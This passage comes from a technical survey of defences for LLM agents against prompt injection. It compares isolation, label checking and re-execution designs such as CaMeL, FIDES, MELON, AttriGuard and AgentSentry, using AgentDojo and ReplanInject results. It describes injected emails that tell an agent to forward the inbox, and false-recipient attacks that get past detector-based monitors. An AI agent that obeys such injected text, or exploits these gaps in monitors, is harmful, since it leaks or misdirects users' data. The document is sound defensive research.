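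| Uses the answer to choose between sending a 1 and a 0 | leaks, because both numbers are public and pass the label check |

The third agent models CaMeL's normal mode, in which labels follow data but not conditions. Dongol did not analyze CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to close this gap. The second agent shows why relative security does not measure usefulness. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so a monitor that blocks everything is secure by this standard.

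### When the plan has to depend on an email

SME's transparency theorem guarantees that SME preserves the behavior of programs that were already noninterfering. For agents, the closest equivalent of such a program is what Costa and colleagues call a data-independent task, which one fixed sequence of tool calls and a final response can complete whatever the data is. Summarizing three emails and sending the result to Dana is an example, because the planner can use handles in place of the emails' contents.

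A request such as "Do what the caterer's email asks" is different because the right actions depend on the email. An agent that carries it out correctly lets untrusted data change its actions, which is interference by definition. No transparency theorem covers such a task, and any mechanism that fully enforces noninterference must change how the agent behaves. The designs can handle these tasks only by making exceptions.

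FIDES makes an exception for answers that carry little information. If the user asks it to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting, the planner queries the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer about whether the email contains a request, and reads that answer. If it is yes, the planner has the model extract the details and passes on a handle to them. A single bit is unlikely to contain an injection, so a policy can allow the planner to continue. The attacker can still control whether the event is created and what it says.

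LLMbda has an "endorse" command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. In one example, the quarantined model assigns an email to one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category for use in the subject line of a reply. With n categories, an attacker controls at most log₂ n bits. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement weakens only integrity, so neither untrusted inputs nor endorsement can cause secrets to leak. However, the language doesn't prevent a planner from endorsing too much unless the developer adds restrictions.

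A user can also make the decision. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia gives the planner the applicable policies and lets it ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each of the ten actions. The agent then treats the email as trusted text, so if the user overlooks an injection in it, all ten actions lose their protection.

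Prudentia offers no equivalent for releasing secrets, because Kolluri and colleagues think that whether private data should be shared depends too much on the recipient and situation. The user approves each such call separately. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced total requests to the user by a factor of up to 1.9.

### What isolation achieves without label checks

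AgentDojo consists of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), along with injections meant to divert the agent. Costa and colleagues count only 20 of the tasks as data-dependent, 16 of them in banking and Slack.

Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare three planners, all with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a planner that reads everything, 21 against FIDES, which can open handles, and none against a planner that can pass handles on but never open them. With policy checks, no injection succeeded against any of the three. But when there were no attacks or policy checks, the planner that could not open handles completed only 38% of the Slack tasks, compared with 64% for FIDES and 93% for the planner that reads everything.

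Garby and colleagues divided the attacks by whether isolation alone should stop them. The banking setting has 16 user tasks and 9 injections, which make 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file access that the program for the user's task would never contain. For instance, an injected payment instruction cannot succeed if the program only summarizes transactions. In the other 47 pairs, the program already contains the calls that the attacker needs. About two-thirds of the attacks therefore test mainly whether the agent plans before reading untrusted data, and provide little evidence about its label checks.

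They then compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent written in LLMbda. Randori first practises its program in an artificial environment, where it can safely learn from errors, and only then runs it on real data. This replaces CaMeL's leaky retry loop. The table gives the share of banking tasks completed without attacks:

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
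| Randori, label checks on, no endorsement | not tested | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Policy checks roughly halved CaMeL's usefulness. Without them, only 5 of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and with them none did. The attacks were fixed in advance, however, and an attacker who knew about the gaps in CaMeL's label tracking might do better.

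Randori's figures do not prove that a sound interpreter is more useful than CaMeL's, because Randori also has looser rules. It enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data. The figures also come from just 16 tasks, so each percentage has a margin of error of around 20 points or more.

Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both successful attacks occurred in the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file and the attacker replaces the bill. Without endorsement, both the attack and the honest task fail. Labels cannot distinguish the two cases because an untrusted file determines the payment in both.

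### Tests on tasks that depend on the data

AgentDojo has few tasks of this kind, so *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark with 45 tasks. In 43 of them, the plan depends at least partly on untrusted content that also contains the injection. The comparison includes Progent, whose planner reads tool results directly. In Progent, a language model writes a policy for the tools and updates it as results arrive.

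These are the results with GPT-4.1. The last column assumes a user who rejects every approval request that shows the attacker's call:

| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks on ReplanInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 26.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
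| FIDES, with approvals | 46.0% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 64.0% | 35.4% | 11.9% |
| Trident | 64.0% | 54.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, the policy denied a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the necessary information. Most of these tasks require interference, so even a fully transparent mechanism would not have to preserve them, and the denials are generally not false stops like those of a label-checking monitor.

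Progent keeps the agent more useful because its planner can respond to what it reads, but this also lets an injection influence the plan and the policy updates. If the user approves every update, attacks succeed in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model. With Trident, they succeed in at most 4.8% of runs if the user approves everything.

The ranking depends on the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of the ReplanInject tasks under attack, more than Trident's 64.4%. But in 90% of those runs, FIDES's planner read text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user's judgment protected the agent. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against the same model, even without a defence. The experiments used older models because newer ones resist these standard injections, which would make it hard to see what each defence adds.

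Trident's advantage is also smaller where the plan depends most on the content. In 18 of the tasks, the content determines which actions to take and how many. Trident completed 22% to 41% of these under attack, depending on the model. In three others, the user says only something like "Do what this email says". When the user approved every request, attacks on these three succeeded in 14% to 28% of runs, because the attacker's instruction looks just like the ones the user asked the agent to follow.

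## Re-running an agent without the untrusted data

An isolated planner never reads untrusted text, and there is no second run of the agent that does. Several other defences run an agent more than once, which makes them look more like SME. Working out what SME would require of an agent makes it clearer how much they share with it.

### What SME of an agent would require

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Read my unread emails and send Dana a summary." There are three unread emails. Two come from colleagues and count as trusted. The third comes from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Sent messages are trusted outputs, and the user's screen is an untrusted one. SME then gives these two runs:

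| Step | Trusted run | Untrusted run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | receives the colleagues' two emails | receives all three emails |
| Send a message | sends Dana a summary of two emails | tries to forward the inbox, but the mechanism skips the call |
| Show the final answer | skips this output | shows an answer that may contain the stranger's text |

The stranger cannot cause the forwarding, whatever the email contains, because the run that sends messages never receives that email. But Dana learns nothing about the third email, even if it is harmless. SME's transparency theorem does not cover this task, because the task makes a trusted output depend on untrusted text.

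Two levels require two runs. If all three emails came from unrelated senders who should not influence one another's outputs, every combination of senders would be a level, and the agent could need eight runs.

Language models also choose their words partly at random. This preserves soundness if the trusted run's random numbers do not depend on untrusted text, but for transparency, both runs should also use the same random numbers at corresponding steps. Suppose the agent picks one of several free times for a meeting, and the trusted run sends the invitation while the untrusted run shows the time on the screen. With separate random numbers, the two times may differ even if nobody attacks the agent. Sharing random numbers is difficult with commercial models. In *AttriGuard*, which describes one of the defences below, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose the least random setting and fixed the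 random seeds where they could. Their results still varied occasionally, which they attribute mainly to providers sending requests to different model or server configurations.

Each tool call should take effect only once. The trusted run sends the message, and the untrusted run reuses the reply "message sent". SME matches such replies by position, which can mislead an agent. In the example, the untrusted run tries to forward the inbox but receives the confirmation for the message to Dana, so its final answer may say that it forwarded the inbox when it didn't.

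Every tool also needs a default result that the agent can work with, such as an empty inbox or a blank page. An error message would be just as secure, but the agent might keep retrying. As with an isolated planner's handles, the default must not reveal how many untrusted items exist, so in the example the mechanism omits the third email completely.

Two full runs use about twice as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, as one run. If both runs use the same random numbers, they are identical until the first untrusted result arrives, so a system could execute the early steps once and split afterwards, as FSME does for ordinary programs. This would save little in the inbox task, where the agent reads untrusted text after its first call. The later steps, which would still run twice, also cost more because agents usually send their whole history to the model at every step.

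### AttriGuard: repeating a decision with weaker instructions

AttriGuard keeps the untrusted text but tries to remove its power to give orders. At every step, it does the following:

1. The agent proposes tool calls based on the real history.
2. Another language model rewrites the latest tool results so that they read less like instructions.
3. The agent proposes calls again, with the same user request and the same past actions but with the rewritten results.
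4. A call from step 1 passes if the same call appears in step 3. If only the tool matches, a language model judges whether the difference in arguments is acceptable.
5. The system executes the calls that pass, in their original form, and answers the others with a warning.

The rewriting has three levels. The first turns code-like structures into prose. The second also turns commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a neutral statement that the text asks for one to be sent. The third also removes reasons for acting, such as a claim that a payment is needed to finish the task. AttriGuard normally uses the second level. Reusing the agent's real past actions in step 3 keeps small differences in planning from adding up until the two runs no longer match.

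He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo. They excluded attacks that only change the agent's text, as well as tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine the action, leaving 882 attack cases. With AttriGuard, none of four standard kinds of attack succeeded, while without a defence the average success rate was 16.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% with Llama 3.3 70B. Under attack, the Gemini agent completed 52.3% of tasks with AttriGuard and 42.7% without it, and the Llama agent completed about 48% in both cases. When there were no attacks, AttriGuard lowered the Llama agent's score from 59.8% to 54.4% but raised the Gemini agent's from 57.6% to 67.4%.

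One of their experiments comes closer to SME by executing the calls that the agent chose based on the rewritten results. With GPT-4.1-mini, this lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 67.0% to 54.4%, because rewriting also damages information that the task needs. SME would withhold the text completely, so the agent would probably complete even fewer tasks.

He and colleagues say that AttriGuard is not provably robust. They also tested it against an attacker who knows the defence and can try 200 versions of an injection in each of 61 cases. This attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. Every successful attack made the agent visit a particular website, which the attacker could present as a source of further information on the user's task.

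### MELON: hiding the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides the trusted data instead. It relies on the observation that once an agent obeys an injection, its actions hardly depend on the user's request. The second run receives all the tool results so far, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request and asks the model to summarize the content and follow any instructions in it.

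In the inbox task, the masked run would try to forward the inbox, because the stranger's email is its only source of specific instructions. MELON stores this call without executing it. If the real agent later proposes a similar call, MELON stops the agent. MELON keeps calls from earlier steps because the masked run often follows an injection before the real agent does. To compare two calls, it converts each into a vector and checks whether the vectors' cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients.

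MELON therefore treats a match between the runs as a sign of an attack, while AttriGuard treats a mismatch as one. Neither masked run corresponds to SME's trusted run, which receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on the 629 attack cases then in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.2%. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 69.1% to 58.8% under attack and from 80.4% to 68.0% without attacks. MELON checks only tool calls, and most of the attacks it missed in a closer analysis worked through the agent's text, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

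MELON also raised nine false alarms in the 97 tasks without attacks. In one of them, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to transfer money to a certain account. The masked run also makes the transfer call, so the calls match. Zhu and colleagues consider all nine cases real security risks, because the user tells the agent to follow outside instructions without checking them.

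The paper's full title calls the defence "provable", but the proof covers an extended version with n different masking prompts. This version averages their similarity scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If the expected score for an attack is μ > θ, the probability of missing it is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With 100 prompts and a gap of 0.2, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. It requires the scores to be independent. It also assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average, which a clever attacker would try to change. SME's soundness proof needs no such assumption about the attacker's text.

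### AgentSentry: masking and cleaning together

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, combine both ideas. Each time a tool returns data, their system can replay the next decision in four ways without executing anything:

| | Real tool results | Cleaned tool results |
|---|---|---|
| **User's request** | the agent's normal decision | does the same call still appear? |
| **Masking prompt** | does the content try to control the agent? | does the induced call disappear? |

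The masking prompt makes the model quote any text meant to control the agent, along with the tool call that text would cause. Deleting the quoted text gives the cleaned results. The main test raises an alarm if cleaning removes both the agent's proposed call, with the user's request unchanged, and the call induced under the masking prompt.

In the inbox task, the masking prompt should expose the instruction to forward the inbox. AgentSentry raises an alarm if the real agent also proposes to forward it but stops doing so after cleaning. If the agent still proposes only the summary for Dana, the main test lets it continue. Two other tests check for influence that grows over three consecutive tool results and for an induced call that the agent proposes only later.

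After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned results. The system allows a new call only if policy permits the tool and if trusted data or the remaining text supports the sensitive arguments. In one set of office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92.3% of the tasks this way, compared with 55.4% when an alarm ended the task.

Zhang and colleagues tested the three defences on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. These are their results for GPT-4o, with the attack columns averaged over three kinds of attack:

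| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | False alarms | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 26.2% |
| MELON | 56.7% | 23.7% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
| AttriGuard | 73.2% | 25.8% | 72.3% | 4.2% |
| AgentSentry | 76.3% | 2.1% | 74.1% | 0.0% |

AgentSentry also stopped every attack with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max. AttriGuard did worse than in its developers' tests, which used other models and left out some cases, so a 0% attack success rate on one version of a benchmark is weak evidence of how a defense will do on another. In a harder test, where injections took effect after a delay, passed through the agent's memory or came in pieces from several sources, 11 of 96 attacks (11.5%) succeeded against AgentSentry and 71 succeeded against AttriGuard.

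### What the extra runs cost

He and colleagues measured the costs of several defences with Llama 3.3 70B under attack, and Zhang and colleagues measured AgentSentry with Qwen3-Max. The table gives multiples of the cost without a defence:

| Defence | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| AttriGuard | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| CaMeL | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| AgentSentry, under attack | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| AgentSentry, no attack | 2.5 | 2.2 |

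The first three token figures cover only the input to the agent's own model, so they leave out AttriGuard's rewriting and judging. AgentSentry's figures include all its model calls. AgentSentry needs fewer than four extra calls per step because it reuses the agent's normal decision and skips the cleaned replays when there is nothing to delete.

SME with two levels would roughly double the number of tokens used. Isolating the planner does not necessarily use fewer, as CaMeL's figures show. Measurements taken during attacks can also understate a defence's overhead. With Gemini, AttriGuard used only 7% more input tokens than the undefended agent, but the undefended agent had used many of its tokens to carry out the attackers' tasks.

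### Why the soundness proof does not carry over

Write A(r, u) for the call that an agent proposes when it has the trusted data r and the untrusted text u. SME executes

A(r, default),

which does not contain u. AttriGuard executes

A(r, u), if it is close enough to A(r, w(u)),

where w(u) is the rewritten text. The executed call depends on u, and so does the call used for comparison. Two versions of the stranger's email can therefore both pass the test and lead to different messages, which violates noninterference. MELON and AgentSentry also normally execute A(r, u) when their tests raise no alarm. All three are detectors, whose security depends on recognising an attack.

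A stricter comparison would come much closer to SME. Suppose the second run received a fixed default in place of the untrusted data, both runs shared their random numbers, and the agent stopped at the first call that differed at all between them. The agent would then execute only calls that the second run also makes, and the attacker could influence only where the agent stops. The multi-execution monitor by Zanarini and colleagues gives this kind of guarantee for ordinary programs. Under this rule, an agent could not even send Dana a summary of the stranger's email, because the second run could not produce the same text.

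The difference matters most when the attacker needs only to change an argument. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the summary to the event's organizer, and the stranger's email gives the attacker's address as the organizer's. The email contains no instruction, and the agent was going to send a message anyway.

| Mechanism | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| SME | the trusted run never receives the false address, so the attacker cannot choose the recipient |
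| AttriGuard | rewriting keeps names and addresses, so both runs propose the same recipient and the call passes |
| MELON | the masked run finds no instruction to follow, so it has no matching call and the message goes out |
| AgentSentry | the masking prompt finds no text to delete, so the call passes |

These outcomes follow from the algorithms if the models behave as intended. Zhang and colleagues observed the last one when they tested 19 working attacks designed to exploit AgentSentry's mechanism. Two survived, and both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The paper by He and colleagues excludes requests that explicitly leave a choice like the recipient to untrusted content.

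An injection that openly orders a change of recipient is easier to catch. If the user names Dana and the email contains an order to write to someone else, the agent should still choose Dana in AttriGuard's second run. The two runs then use the same tool with different recipients, and the judge has instructions to reject a suspicious new recipient.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines arguments separately for this reason. It searches earlier tool results for the text that an argument came from. A language model then decides whether that text contains an injection, and if so, the system masks it and has the agent choose again. This would find the sentence with the false address, but the model would still have to recognise an ordinary-looking sentence as malicious. A rule that requires a trusted recipient, as in FIDES, avoids this judgment because it depends on where the address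 came from. But it would also block the message if the address were genuine.

### Regenerating an answer from fewer documents

Repeated runs can also make label checking less restrictive. When a language model reads several documents, a cautious system labels the model's answer with the join of all their labels, so one stranger's email makes the whole answer untrusted. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), tries to avoid this by leaving out documents that the answer does not need.

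Suppose the user asks when a meeting starts, and both the colleagues' emails and the stranger's email mention the time. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question with all three emails.
2. The system measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer with only the colleagues' emails.
3. If the answer is still likely enough, the model answers again from the colleagues' emails alone.
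4. The system returns the new answer with the label "trusted" and discards the old one.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the words of the answer. For example, if each word has a probability of 0.8 with all the emails and 0.5 with only the colleagues' emails, perplexity rises by 0.75, from 1.25 to 2. The system accepts the smaller set if the increase is at most a chosen limit λ, so it would accept the colleagues' emails with λ = 1 but not with λ = 0.5.

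If there are more labels, the system starts with the join of all of them and tries successively less restrictive ones. For each label, it keeps all documents that may flow to it, so it does not have to test every possible set of documents. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that this search finds every least restrictive label that meets the limit if adding documents never makes the answer less likely. Real models do not always satisfy this condition, and the search may then miss a less restrictive label.

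On three datasets, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases. For conversations with an agent, its label was less restrictive in more than 85% of cases than the label from a baseline in which the model itself predicts the label. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use the method, although their version of it does not.

Regeneration guarantees that the stranger's email could not have influenced the content of the new answer, even if the measurement in step 2 was wrong, because the email was not among the model's inputs. SME's trusted run is safe for the same reason. The guarantee requires that the documents are labeled correctly and that the question does not itself depend on untrusted text.

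The choice of label has no such protection, because step 2 depends on an answer that the model produced from all the documents. Take a secrecy example, in which a public memo denies that a company plans a merger, and a secret memo either confirms or contradicts this. Someone with public access asks whether there will be a merger:

| Secret memo | Answer from both memos | Answer likely from the public memo alone? | What the public receives |
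|---|---|---|---|
| confirms the denial | no | yes | "no" |
| contradicts it | yes | no | nothing, because the answer stays secret |

The missing answer reveals the secret, even though the public never receives text that the model wrote with the secret memo. The earlier program that counted its inputs leaked in the same way, through the label on its output. In the integrity version, a stranger's email can determine whether the agent gets a trusted answer. SME avoids the leak by giving the public the answer from the public memo, whatever the secret memo contains.

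Other researchers instead try to measure how much each input influenced the original answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and suggests removing or changing inputs to see how the agent's actions change. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) calculate how strongly the model's output reacts to small changes in the numbers that represent a passage. In their example of a job application with a hidden instruction, the instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation and the employer's criteria contribute 27. They prove in Lean that, under certain conditions, the measure does not underestimate the effect of such small changes. The proof does not cover replacing a whole email with another, the kind of change noninterference concerns.
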